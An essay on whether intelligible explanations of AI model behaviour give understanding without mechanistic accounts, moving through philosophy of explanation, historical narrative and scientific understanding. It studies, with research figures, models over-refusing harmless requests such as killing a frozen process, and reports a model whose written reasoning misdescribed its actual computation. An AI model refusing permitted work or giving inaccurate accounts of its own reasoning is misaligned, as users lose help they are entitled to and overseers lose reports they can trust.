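# Whether Intelligible Explanations of AI Model Behaviour Give Understanding Without a Mechanistic Account

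## What it means to explain and to understand a model's behaviour

To explain a model's behaviour is to say why an AI system produced one output and not another. An engineer may give the calculation behind the output, a researcher may describe the internal parts that produced it, and almost anyone may say what the model wanted, believed or misread. Explanations of this last kind are the easiest to give, and they often satisfy the people who hear them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether they give understanding when nobody can describe the underlying mechanism.

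Much of the dispute concerns language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it. The program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and sends the lists through a stack of layers, each of which is one stage of calculation. The list that the network computes at a given layer for a given input is an activation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer keeps the list it receives and adds to it. In simplified form, the scheme that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out is

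$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + m_{\ell}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell}$ is what the layer brings in from other places in the text, and $m_{\ell}$ is the result of further processing on the spot. After the last layer the program computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, and starts again with the slightly longer text.

The model's weights determine all these calculations, and a large model has billions of them. A training procedure sets the weights through many small adjustments, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anyone who has the weights can recompute any output exactly. But the weights are not labelled, and a single unit of the network often responds to several things that seem unrelated to a person. A complete record of the calculation therefore doesn't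 show which parts of it mattered, or what the model would have done with a slightly different request.

### A harmless request and three explanations of its refusal

Suppose a user asks a model, "Can you help me kill a process that has frozen?" A process is a running program, and "kill" is programmers' usual word for forcing one to stop. The model replies that it cannot help with hurting anyone.

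The case is invented, but real models have given similar refusals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces an early chat model's answer to a similar question, a short lecture on why it is wrong to end "any process or life form", and notes that such refusals have become less prominent. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built a test, *XSTest*, from 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and illustrated the contrast with "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6%.

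The most complete explanation of why the invented model refused is the full arithmetic: every weight, the numbers that represent the request, and each multiplication and addition up to the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Anyone with this record can reproduce the refusal. The same procedure gives the reply to any other request, but only by running the whole calculation again. To find out whether "stop" instead of "kill" would have avoided the refusal, they have to run the new sentence through the model and look at the reply, just as the user would.

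A circuit, meaning a set of connected network components said to carry out a task, would explain this refusal differently. In a hypothetical circuit behind it, a component in an early layer responds to "kill" and adds a pattern that stands for violence. Another responds to computing terms and cancels that pattern. A later component detects what remains of the pattern and raises the probability of refusing words. "Process" also has legal and chemical uses, and on its own it is too weak a cue to activate the cancelling component. A reader who knows this can predict that the model will answer "kill a Linux process", and that a truly violent request stuffed with computing terms might also get through. These predictions hold only for requests that the same components handle.

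Most people would give a shorter answer, that the model took "kill" as a threat to somebody. They would then expect "stop" to work, and perhaps a word of reassurance too, but probably not the trick with the computing terms. They base these predictions on how people behave when they think someone is in danger, which means they also assume that the model resembles a person in this respect.

A competing explanation is less dramatic. The harmful examples that developers use to train a model to refuse also contain plenty of innocent wording, such as "Can you help me". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that training links this wording to refusal too. They trained a version of Llama 3 on refusals of harmful requests, mixed with some 22,000 ordinary harmless exchanges. It then refused about 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which contain almost nothing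 that could be mistaken for a threat. When they replaced the ordinary exchanges with 248 harmless examples derived from the harmful requests, the refusal rate fell to about 1%.

So the invented refusal may have nothing to do with the word "kill". We can test this by sending "Can you help me stop a process that has frozen?" If the model refused because it treated "kill" as a threat, it should now answer. If the opening phrase caused the refusal, it may well refuse again. This test is an intervention, which means changing an input or an internal state to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts.

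Some evidence from real refusals counts against the simple form of the threat story. Röttger and colleagues blame oversensitivity to certain words, which fits the story reasonably well. But when they asked their Llama 2 model how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to advise on killing "whether in a video game or in real life", refusing even though its reply mentioned the harmless setting. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that one model's internal representations of wrongly refused requests lie among those of ordinary harmless tasks and away from those of harmful requests. Work reviewed in *Risk and Refusal* (2026) suggests that recognising harm and refusing appear to be separable processes. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a model that had completed only the first, text-predicting stage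 of training never refused "How can I kill a Python process?" in eight tries, though an added token could make it refuse.

### Derivations, mechanisms and stories

Modern philosophy of explanation starts from a standard that the threat story plainly fails. To explain an event, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, is to deduce it from laws. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, after the Greek word for law. Its schema is

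$$\frac{C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_k \qquad L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_r}{E}$$

The C's state particular conditions, the L's state general laws, and the line stands for the deduction of E, the sentence that describes what happened. Their example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury drops for a moment and then climbs. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube with mercury in it and that it is now in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand with heat, mercury much more than glass, and that heat takes time to get through glass. It follows that the tube widens first, so the mercury sinks before it rises.

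Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation of E. E must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must need at least one law, and the premises must be testable and true. On this account, explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether E is already known when someone gives the argument. Hempel later added a version for statistical laws, where the premises make the event highly probable without entailing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a patient who takes penicillin and recovers from a streptococcus infection. A derivation is therefore an argument whose premises entail the outcome or fix its probability. For a chat model that picks its tokens partly at random, the full arithmetic fixes the outcome's probability.

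By this standard the refusal already has an explanation. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) makes the argument for a network that sorts mammograms by breast density. The classification follows from the weights in the network's 18 layers, the connections between them, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that an image goes into the most probable class. A longer list of these facts makes the deduction harder to read but no less valid. The paper concludes that people lack an explanation they can understand. Whether facts about a single network's weights count as laws is debatable, since philosophers have no agreed test for that, but the arithmetic does entail the output and still leaves nearly everyone as puzzled as before.

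Deduction has a deeper problem, which is that a deduction can meet all four requirements without explaining its conclusion. The standard example is a flagpole. A pole of height $h$, with the sun at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\theta$. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this seems to explain the length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow, using the same law in the form $h = s\tan\theta$. Both deductions meet the four requirements, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. The usual diagnosis is that an explanation has to cite causes, and the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Similarly, if a model refused all requests containing "kill" and no others, we could deduce from a refusal that the user had typed the word,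 but the refusal would not explain why the user typed it.

A mechanistic account cites causes by describing the parts of a system, what each does, and how together they produce the behaviour. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, in terms of ribosomes, strands of RNA and the steps in which they bind and move. Erasmus and colleagues think neural networks can be explained this way too, at levels ranging from electronic hardware to whole layers with a recognisable job. The full arithmetic also runs in causal order, so the flagpole example is no objection to it, but it does not divide the network into parts with jobs. In AI research, Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for work that engages with a model's internals and backs its causal claims with interventions. In the invented case, researchers would remove the violence pattern from the activations and check that the model now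 answers. Even a circuit that passes such a test may be one of several that contribute to the behaviour.

The threat story is a different kind of explanation, an intelligible one, which makes an outcome make sense to a person without deriving it. Hempel and Oppenheim distrusted such explanations because a feeling of familiarity is too easy to produce. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel, a town has been through long and heavy bombing, and we find it just as easy to understand that its people's morale collapsed as that they grew defiant. The model's refusal is similar. If the model had answered, people would have said that it saw "process" and knew what the user meant. Hempel and Oppenheim still allowed explanations that cite motives, but they asked for some way of testing whether the motive was there, and for general laws that connect it with the action. The threat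 story has neither yet, but someone could supply them.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a model's output is plausible if it convinces the people who read it, and faithful if it is true to the process that produced the output. AI researchers already used both terms but often conflated these separate properties. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged them to keep the two apart.

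Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a program that learns from reasons people wrote and then writes reasons for a model's decisions. Its reasons will seem fitting to a person, whatever the model computed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, gives a real example. It cites an analysis of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the internal work resembled looking up a rough total for numbers of about that size, but the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. The full arithmetic of a model's computation is faithful without being plausible, since it includes every operation but no reader would find it convincing.

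An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words a model relied on, but highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlighted words look sensible, and they make better decisions even though the highlighting is false every time. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve any human judgement. They worry that a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend might mistake a plausible explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

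The threat story is plausible, and if the invented circuit caused the refusal, it would also be roughly faithful, because a pattern that represents violence triggered the refusal. If the phrase "Can you help me" triggered it instead, the story would be just as plausible but false. In the chain-of-thought paper, Barez and colleagues use a definition that lets a faithful explanation leave out most of the computation, as long as it identifies all the causally important factors and how they relate. The threat story wouldn't meet that definition even if the invented circuit caused the refusal, because it omits the component that should have cancelled the violence pattern's effect. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short of the whole computation loses something, so they ask when one is "sufficiently faithful" for practical use.

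### Whether an intelligible explanation is enough

To understand a model's behaviour is to grasp why it happens in a way that supports correct inferences about other cases. The question is whether an intelligible explanation can give this understanding when no mechanistic account is available.

Some philosophers think people can understand a model's behaviour without a mechanistic account. Andrés Páez, as Erasmus and colleagues report, holds that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible but that people can understand such systems by other means, such as simpler models built to interpret them. Will Fleisher has argued that an idealised causal model, which leaves out or distorts much of the detail, may be enough. On this view, a user who correctly believes that the model refuses prompts containing violent words, and knows nothing else about it, understands something about its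 behaviour.

Those who answer no disagree about what is missing. Michael Strevens holds that understanding requires grasping a correct scientific explanation, and Kareem Khalifa that it requires something close to scientific knowledge of one. Both conditions rule out an explanation that is merely convincing, but neither, as stated, requires an account of the model's circuits. Hempel and Oppenheim note that people often feel they understand something only when they know its inner mechanism, but they also count a law connecting observable features as an explanation. The argument for looking inside the model comes from AI research. Two models can give identical answers on every test even though one relies on a brittle shortcut, and an explanation that fits the answers will fit both models. How much this counts against the explanation depends on whether anyone needs to know what happens when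 the shortcut fails.

Others therefore answer that a mechanistic account is needed only for some purposes. In their survey of mechanistic work, Barez and colleagues think it most necessary for finding intentions that a model's outputs hide, for showing that a model lacks some ability, and for guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs anyone has tested. Less demanding methods may be enough elsewhere, since mechanistic analysis takes a lot of computing and researchers' time and doesn't ensure control over the behaviour it describes. The user with the frozen program needs only to learn that "stop" works better than "kill", but a developer who wants to fix the false refusals and keep the justified ones has to know whether the fault lies in the word, the opening phrase or a cancelling component that failed to respond.

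## How a story makes an outcome intelligible without deriving it

The explanation that a model refused a request because it took "kill" as a threat is a very short story, and historians have long explained events by telling longer ones. A narrative explanation orders events so that a reader can follow how one led to the next. The historian G. M. Trevelyan gave one for the English Revolution of 1688–89, which the philosopher William Dray quotes in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, the last chapter of his *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). Trevelyan wrote that at the end of Charles II's reign, nothing seemed less likely than that England would soon be free and peaceful. It seemed that either the royal despotism would continue, in the pay of France, or another violent upheaval would overthrow it without settling anything. Then James II came to the throne and united Tories and Whigs,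 the Church and the Dissenters, against himself. These old enemies made peace and used the opportunity to reach a true settlement.

Trevelyan selected a few events from several crowded years and put them in order. He linked them by saying that James drove the old enemies together. He chose the settlement as the ending and presented every earlier event as helping or hindering it. A reader who has followed him that far will accept the ending, although nothing in the account entails it. Trevelyan says that the chance was "neither missed nor abused", so presumably it could have been missed or abused.

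### Whether a history is an unfinished derivation

Carl Hempel thought that accounts like this were unfinished derivations. In a 1942 article, six years before he and Oppenheim published their deductive schema, he held that explanation in history has the same logical form as explanation in physics. He called what historians actually write an "explanation sketch". As Dray reports the view, a sketch vaguely indicates the relevant laws and conditions, and further research has to fill it out. The laws are missing partly because they are too familiar to mention. Karl Popper, who held a similar view, gave the example of explaining the partition of Poland in 1772 by Poland's inability to resist the combined power of Russia, Prussia and Austria. Popper thought this explanation tacitly uses the law that if two armies are about equally well armed and led, and one has vastly more men, the other never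 wins. The law behind Trevelyan's account might be that old enemies unite against a ruler who threatens them both. That law surely has exceptions, and Hempel admitted that it is usually very hard to state such laws precisely and still have them fit the evidence.

Even a historian who had the law might explain less than it seems. More than twenty years later Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, separated harmless gaps from serious ones. If we say that butter melted because someone put it in a hot pan, we leave out a law that anyone could supply. Freud's explanation of a slip of his own pen has a worse gap. One September he wrote the date "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes. He had few patients at the time, one was due to arrive on that day in October, and he concluded that the slip expressed a wish for the day to come. Suppose we grant Freud a law that the slips of a person with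 a strong wish always express the wish. Let $W$ be the class of slips that would have expressed his wish in some way, and $F$ the class of slips that consist in writing that particular date. Then, for Freud's slip $s$,

$$\text{premises} \vdash s \in W, \qquad F \subsetneq W, \qquad \text{premises} \nvdash s \in F$$

The premises entail that Freud would make some slip expressing the wish, but he set out to explain the particular slip he made. Hempel calls this a partial explanation and thinks many historians offer nothing stronger. Trevelyan's account may well be another example, since a law about threatened enemies might entail that the parties would resist James somehow, but their resistance could have ended in another civil war.

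Dray denied that the missing laws were part of the explanation. He argued that a historian can judge that particular circumstances brought about an event without knowing a general law that covers both. Hempel replied that he had not meant to describe how people write their explanations. He compared his account to the strict standard of mathematical proof. Working mathematicians skip steps, but logicians can still use the standard to judge whether a skipped step matters. Hempel also counted explanations from statistical laws as complete.

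The comparison with proofs works only if the missing steps can be supplied. A mathematician can usually write out a skipped step on request. Historians have no laws to insert, as Roth (2020) points out in *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation*, and he gives a reason to expect that they never will. They explain events under descriptions that only hindsight supplies. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto, is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618, not even an ideal observer who recorded everything as it happened. A physicist knows in advance which descriptions of a moving body matter, such as its mass and velocity, and can look for laws that connect them. Historians have no such list, and later events keep adding new descriptions of earlier ones. This is a strong argument against expecting laws of revolutions or settlements.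 It is a weaker reply to Hempel's point about Freud, because an account can explain less than it seems to whether or not there are any laws.

*Hempel after 70 years* (2012) calls the debate that Hempel started "fruitless", but it led some philosophers to ask what readers of a history are doing if they aren't deducing anything. W. B. Gallie answered that they are following a story, much as spectators follow a game. Velleman's *Narrative Explanation* (2003) includes a summary of this view by Louis Mink, another philosopher of history. In Mink's summary, a spectator at a cricket match knows from early on that the county team will win, lose or draw, but doesn't know which. Someone reading about separated lovers is in the same position. The promise of some outcome lets the reader follow events, through accidents, towards a conclusion that they lead to but don't necessitate. Hempel saw this lack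 of necessity as a gap, but Gallie considered it normal for a story.

Mink cared less about suspense, since readers of history often know the ending already. He thought understanding comes at the end, when a reader can take in the whole sequence at once. In *Treasure Island*, every major event bears on the hunt for the treasure, including those that hinder it. As Velleman notes, a reader can see this without learning why the hunt succeeded.

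### Emotional closure

If readers can grasp a story as a whole without learning why it ended as it did, perhaps they have not understood its causes, though many writers assume they have. Noël Carroll, for instance, holds that events form a narrative only if the earlier ones were causally necessary, in the circumstances, for the later ones. Velleman takes a counterexample from Aristotle. A man murders Mitys, and later a statue of Mitys falls on the murderer and kills him. Nobody pushed the statue, and the murder did not make it fall. It is still a good story, because the murder makes us indignant and the murderer's death satisfies our indignation.

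On Velleman's account, a sequence of events becomes a story when it takes an audience through a familiar pattern of feelings and ends on a feeling that can last. Fear and hope make poor endings, because frightened people try to escape and hopeful people are waiting for something. Grief and gratification can last, because they respond to a loss or a gain that is already final. At the end, the audience knows how it feels about the whole series of events. Velleman calls the idea of a plot without causality absurd, but he thinks causes don't explain why a story satisfies us in the way it does.

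He then says that stories encourage an audience that has settled its feelings about some events to believe that it also knows how they came about. The audience "mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure". The mistake is worse because people sensibly give more credence to an account that explains more. This habit misleads us about Mitys's murderer. Such a strange coincidence should make us doubt the report, but the death fits the crime so well that we are inclined to believe it.

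Velleman offers no experiments and asks readers to examine their own reactions. Trevelyan's passage fits his description rather well. It begins close to despair, reaches what Trevelyan calls a "miracle", and ends in relief on behalf of "our ancestors". A reader's relief is no evidence that James made the difference, but historians can check that causal claim separately by asking whether Tories and Whigs actually cooperated, and whether they had shown any sign of it before James became king. Velleman says that audiences can avoid the mistake. He has identified one source of false confidence in stories, but he has not shown how many of them are false.

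### How one event bears on another

Some stories make an outcome intelligible while hardly moving anybody. Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, borrows one from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagines writing a letter of recommendation for a job candidate. The candidate gets the job, meets a partner there, and eventually has grandchildren who would not otherwise have existed. Siegel compares four explanations of the grandchildren, which in shortened form are:

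- Lewis's letter caused them to exist.
- The letter got the candidate a job at Cornell. The candidate met a partner while teaching there, they had children, and their children had children.
- The letter caused them to exist. Lewis wrote it because the dissertation impressed him, the post office delivered it, and an admirer of Lewis was on the hiring committee.
- The letter got the candidate a teaching job. The candidate met Y in 1991. A and B were born. The grandchildren were born.

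Only the Cornell version makes sense to someone who knows nothing else about these people. The version with the post office gives plenty of true causes, but they all come from the beginning of the story. The version with Y, A and B mentions the right events but leaves out how they are connected. So a storyteller has to select the right events and describe them so that their connections are clear. The Cornell version does both without arousing fear or hope, which suggests that Velleman's emotional pattern is not the only thing that makes a story intelligible.

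Siegel argues that all four versions explain the grandchildren but only the Cornell version gives understanding. Explanation here is meant in the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist sense, in which X explains Y if changing X would change Y in a predictable way. To understand Y, a person must also represent X as bearing on Y, the way readers of *Treasure Island* see each event as bearing on the hunt. In Siegel's view, describing a mechanism often makes this possible. The gas law $pV = nRT$ relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but someone may not see how heat raises the pressure until they learn how the molecules move and strike the container's walls.

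Siegel adds that the causal relations must be real. Someone who sees a false cause as bearing on an outcome has only a sense of understanding. But Siegel treats "bearing on" as a way of representing causes that we can't define any further and that is neither accurate nor inaccurate in itself. A person can't tell from representing a cause this way whether it is real, so a reader can still make Velleman's mistake even though Siegel's definition of understanding excludes it.

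Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, starts from the causes instead of the reader. She thinks that coherence is a low bar, because we expect any hypothesis to be consistent before we even consider it. On her account, a narrative explanation is a causal explanation of a single event whose link with its first relevant cause is unstable, meaning that the link holds only under a few background conditions. Lewis's letter is like this. It leads to the grandchildren only if the candidate takes the job, meets that partner, and so on. The storyteller fills in the events between, and each of them should make the outcome more probable. If $b$ is the beginning, $e$ the end and $m_1, \ldots, m_n$ the events between them, then

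$$\Pr(e \mid b) < \Pr(e \mid b, m_1) < \cdots < \Pr(e \mid b, m_1, \ldots, m_n)$$

Siegel denies that stability can explain why the Cornell version is better, since the path from the letter to the grandchildren is equally fragile however we describe it. That is true, but Farrell's inequality concerns a different fact, that the grandchildren are far more probable given the letter, the job, the marriage and the children than given the letter alone.

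If Farrell is right, each relevant event added to a story brings it closer to one of Hempel's statistical explanations, although storytellers rarely have numbers to offer. But each added event is also one more thing that must have happened for the story to be true. If a story has four intermediate events, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability that all four happened is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. Added detail can therefore make a story a better explanation if it is true, while making it less likely to be true. So besides a rise in the probability of the outcome, Farrell asks for evidence that the events occurred and that events of the one kind cause events of the other.

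Neither Siegel nor Farrell says that an explanation must be a story to give understanding. Prescott-Couch (2024), in *Narrative Understanding*, defends the story form itself, while agreeing with its critics that stories convey causes haphazardly. Prescott-Couch argues that a story changes what people can do with the information they have. An ordinary phone book and one sorted by number contain the same information, but only the second lets us look up a name from a number. The main example is *Evicted*, the sociologist Matthew Desmond's book about landlords and tenants in Milwaukee. A reader who has imagined families losing their homes may work out how a new policy would affect the children's schooling more quickly than someone who has studied only a causal model.

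Prescott-Couch also answers Velleman on feelings, arguing that emotions can be fitting or unfitting responses to the facts and that a good story can teach people to respond fittingly. Both parts of the defence assume that the storyteller has the facts right, but a story can be convenient without being accurate, like a phone book sorted by number whose numbers are wrong. Whether stories make people quicker or better at drawing inferences is an empirical question, which examples alone can't settle.

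### From a possible story to the actual one

Dray also replied to Hempel that some explanations don't need to show that an event was necessary, or even likely. His example is a radio commentary on a baseball game. The announcer said that a long ball was going to hit high up on the fence, and then that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not see how he could have. There was a scorekeeper's platform behind centre field, and the fielder had run up the ladder.

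Once the listeners know about the ladder, they are no longer puzzled, even though they haven't learned why the fielder tried so hard or any law about fielders. Dray calls this explaining how-possibly. The listeners had presumed the catch was impossible, and the ladder removes their reason for thinking so. Asking what made the catch inevitable would be a different question. Dray reads Trevelyan in roughly the same way. The settlement had looked very improbable, but it no longer does once we add James to the situation. Trevelyan's account can succeed at this even if it fails as a derivation.

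The fielder really did climb the ladder, so Dray's example also explains what actually happened. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2011) distinguishes three ways philosophers have since used the term "how-possibly explanation": removing an apparent contradiction, as Dray does; offering a potential explanation without claiming that it is true; and giving a partial account of a real mechanism. The second sense is the important one for weighing evidence. A how-possibly explanation of this kind describes how something could have come about, without showing that it did come about that way. A listener who only guessed that there might be a ladder would have had one.

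Explaining how something is possible also takes more than showing that it is possible. Listeners who trusted the announcer knew the catch was possible, since it had happened, but they were still baffled. *How to Explain How-Possibly* calls their condition "imaginative frustration". According to the paper, a how-possibly explanation must relieve this frustration, so that the person can imagine how the thing could come about, and must also be a potential explanation of why it actually did.

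Farrell's main example shows what evidence each of these achievements needs. In *Mothers and Others*, Sarah Blaffer Hrdy proposes an account of how the human mind evolved. Humans are exceptionally cooperative, use language, and have a complex grasp of what others think. Chimpanzees and bonobos share an ancestor with us but did not develop the same set of abilities. Hrdy thinks this ancestor could imitate others, at least in infancy, and had some grasp of other minds. She asks why only our lineage went on to develop the full set.

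General evolutionary theory and a few facts about living apes are enough to show that such a change was possible. Humans exist, and one ancestral species can have descendants with very different minds, so nothing we know about the ancestor rules out human minds. A person can accept all of this and still have no idea how human minds came about.

Hrdy's story lets us imagine a path from the ancestor to ourselves. Some change in the environment favoured cooperative breeding, in which others help a mother raise her young. Children could then take longer to grow up. Natural selection already favoured larger brains, but it could have little effect until there was more time and energy for development. Brains then grew, and selection shaped them into the minds we have. So far, though, this story may be no better than the evolutionary accounts of human behaviour that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard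 Lewontin criticised as "just-so stories".

To make the path credible, researchers need evidence for its causal links. Hrdy used studies of living monkeys to argue that cooperative breeding makes animals more tolerant of sharing food. If cooperatively breeding monkeys had been no more tolerant than other monkeys, that link would have lost its support, but the story would have been just as easy to follow.

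Evidence from monkeys can't show that any of this happened to our ancestors. For a how-actually explanation, researchers need evidence that cooperative breeding arose in the human lineage and came before the longer childhoods and larger brains. If the brains grew first, the story would be wrong even if every causal link in it were real. Researchers also need evidence against other paths to the same result. Farrell reports that theorists typically accept cooperative breeding as an important event in human evolution but think other factors mattered as much or more. So one event in Hrdy's story has wide support as part of what happened, but the story as a whole is incomplete.

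Farrell objects to calling such accounts how-possibly explanations, because Hrdy is proposing what did happen, not just what could have. She suggests that people are tempted to use the label when they see good evidence for the links between events but little evidence that the events happened. The disagreement is partly about what the label means, since it can describe either what an author is claiming or how far the evidence supports the claim.

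Even if researchers confirmed every event in Hrdy's story, the ancestor's abilities would not entail ours. Chimpanzees and bonobos descend from the same ancestor, and someone who knew only what that ancestor was like could not have predicted which of its descendants would learn to talk.

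## What understanding requires beyond a story that makes sense

A burning material combines with oxygen from the air. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought instead that everything inflammable contained a substance they called phlogiston, and that burning released it into the air. On this account, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can take up no more phlogiston, and a metal roasted in air loses its phlogiston and turns into a different substance, which they called a calx. Phlogiston does not exist, but the explanation is easy to follow, and chemists who believed it made important discoveries. Joseph Priestley, for example, isolated oxygen in 1774 and named it "dephlogisticated air".

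Whether these chemists understood burning depends on what understanding requires. Philosophers who require a true explanation say they did not, while those who care more about what people can do with a theory are more willing to say they did, at least in part. The same disagreement arises over whether someone understands a model's refusal if they explain it by saying the model took "kill" as a threat.

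### Grasping a correct explanation

Strevens writes in *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013) that he cannot think of a conversation in which it would be right to say, without many qualifications, that phlogiston theorists understood combustion. On what he calls the simple view, a person understands why something happens if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. They have to grasp both that the facts cited in the explanation hold and that they fit together in the way an explanation requires. If Hempel was right about explanation, for instance, they have to grasp that the premises entail the outcome.

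Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. Suppose Newton's theory of gravity is correct, and someone knows its laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. This person knows the explanation of Kepler's laws. But Strevens thinks they don't yet understand why Kepler's laws hold if they can't see how the entailment works, or have only a vague idea of what Newton's second law means. The simple view is incomplete on this point, because Strevens offers no theory of what grasping is and calls the question perhaps the deepest in philosophy.

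The requirement of correctness is easier to apply. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may see how each step of this account leads to the next, but they surely don't understand how the canyon formed. Strevens allows that they may understand it in a "narrow" sense, which describes only their state of mind and requires only an explanation that would be correct if the world were as they think. But when people say that someone understands something, they almost always mean more than this. Philosophers call understanding factive if it requires the explanation's central claims to be true, and Strevens takes understanding in the ordinary sense to be factive.

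Khalifa also ties understanding to explanation, arguing that philosophers should revise but not abandon the older view that understanding is nothing more than knowledge of an explanation. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, reports that on Khalifa's account a minimal degree of understanding takes only ordinary abilities, such as being able to use the concepts in the explanation. So Khalifa may credit a user with more understanding than Strevens would if the user knows from a researcher that a certain phrase makes a model refuse but has no idea how.

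Since neither philosopher asks for a mechanism, a short account of the refusal could be correct without naming any component of the network, as long as it is right about what made the difference. The threat story is harder to judge because it refers to both a word in the request and a state of the model. If the word "kill" triggered the refusal but nothing in the model resembles taking something as a threat, the story is half right. It would be fully right if "took it as a threat" were just shorthand for "responded to a word linked with violence", but many people who tell the story mean more than that.

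### Theories that people can use

De Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth. A theory is intelligible to scientists if it has qualities that help them use it, and which qualities help depends on their skills and training. As a test, he proposes that a theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, even before working out by how much.

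Scientists need this kind of insight to apply a theory. To explain how a real gas behaves, for example, a physicist has to build a model of it and decide what to leave out, and the theory does not determine these decisions. De Regt's full condition is that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if it has an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.

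Lord Kelvin's test of whether we understand something in physics was whether we can make a mechanical model of it. De Regt regards mechanism as only one of several qualities that can make a theory intelligible, and an unreliable one, since quantum theory showed that physicists can't model everything mechanically. What people find intelligible also changes. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes De Regt as saying that the accepted view in the seventeenth century was that only a mechanics of bodies in contact made sense. A century later, after Newton's success, forces that act at a distance had become the standard.

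The full arithmetic of the network does badly on de Regt's test as an explanation of the refusal. It is entirely true, but nobody can see what it implies without running the calculation. The threat story does very well because anyone can see its implications at once, but passing the test does not show that the story fits the observations.

Phlogiston theory was intelligible to eighteenth-century chemists, who mostly studied the qualities of substances. It gave a single account of burning, breathing and the roasting of metals, and it explained why metals are all shiny and malleable, which Lavoisier's rival oxygen theory did not. Its best-known failure is that the calx left by roasting a metal weighs more than the metal did, although the metal has supposedly lost phlogiston. We now think this was reason enough to reject the theory, but many chemists at the time cared more about qualities than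 quantities and thought weight could change in a reaction. De Regt therefore thinks there is good reason to credit them with some understanding.

A drawback of this tolerance is that just-so stories seem able to meet all of de Regt's conditions, according to a review of his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer adds that de Regt makes the problem worse by treating consistency and fit with the observations as values that scientists may rank and apply differently, rather than as strict requirements. De Regt also accepts that in some contexts a flagpole's shadow does explain the pole's height.

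The just-so objection is serious for stories about AI models, since people can stretch the threat story to fit a model's answering a request as easily as its refusing one. De Regt's view of intelligent design suggests a reply. He denies that it gives understanding, because it has no principles from which anyone could build specific explanations that fit the facts. By the same standard, the threat story would have to imply in advance which requests the model will refuse. The reviewer doubts that de Regt can apply this standard evenly, since de Regt accepts psychology and sociology while admitting that their principles are loose.

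### Orreries, subway maps and useful falsehoods

Peter Lipton argued that some understanding needs no explanation. His example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from Earth, a planet sometimes seems to stop and move backwards across the sky. Someone who plays with an orrery may come to understand why without being able to put it into words. Lipton held that an explanation must be something a person could give, at least to themselves, so he concluded that this person has understanding but no explanation.

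Strevens replies that people can grasp an explanation without being able to state it. Both philosophers agree that the person with the orrery understands something, so they differ mainly over what to call it. Lipton's broader claim matters more for AI models. He pointed out that people learn about causes by observing, experimenting and handling things, and that much of what they learn this way stays unspoken. Someone who has reworded thousands of requests to a chat model may know a good deal about what makes it refuse without being able to put it into words.

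Catherine Elgin questions whether understanding has to rest on truths. Scientific models are full of deliberate falsehoods, and she calls the helpful ones "felicitous falsehoods". She considers a model "true enough" if it departs from the truth only in ways that don't matter, or only in cases we don't care about. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) compares such models to a subway map. The map gets the distances between stations wrong so that passengers can read it easily, but it would be useless if it had the wrong number of lines.

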